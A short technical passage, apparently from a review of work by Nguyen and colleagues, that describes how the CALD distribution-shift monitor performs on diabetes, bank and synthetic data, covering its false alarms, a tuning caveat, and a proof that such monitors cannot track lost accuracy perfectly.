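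CALD was better at telling the two apart, but it also raised false alarms on the diabetes and bank data nearly every time. These scores may slightly overstate its performance, because Nguyen and colleagues chose its learning rate for each dataset using data they knew to be shifted. They report similar average results with a fixed rate. With the rate fixed in advance and 50 trial runs, the chance of a false alarm on unshifted data is at most about 7%.

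Nguyen and colleagues also proved that no monitor of this kind can track lost accuracy perfectly, because it responds to changes anywhere in the inputs, while accuracy changes only when the fraction of inputs in $M$ changes. In an artificial test with two features, they moved the data parallel to the border between the classes, which does not reduce accuracy. CALD rarely raised an alarm when the data moved 0.7 standard deviations, but it did raise alarms at 2.1.
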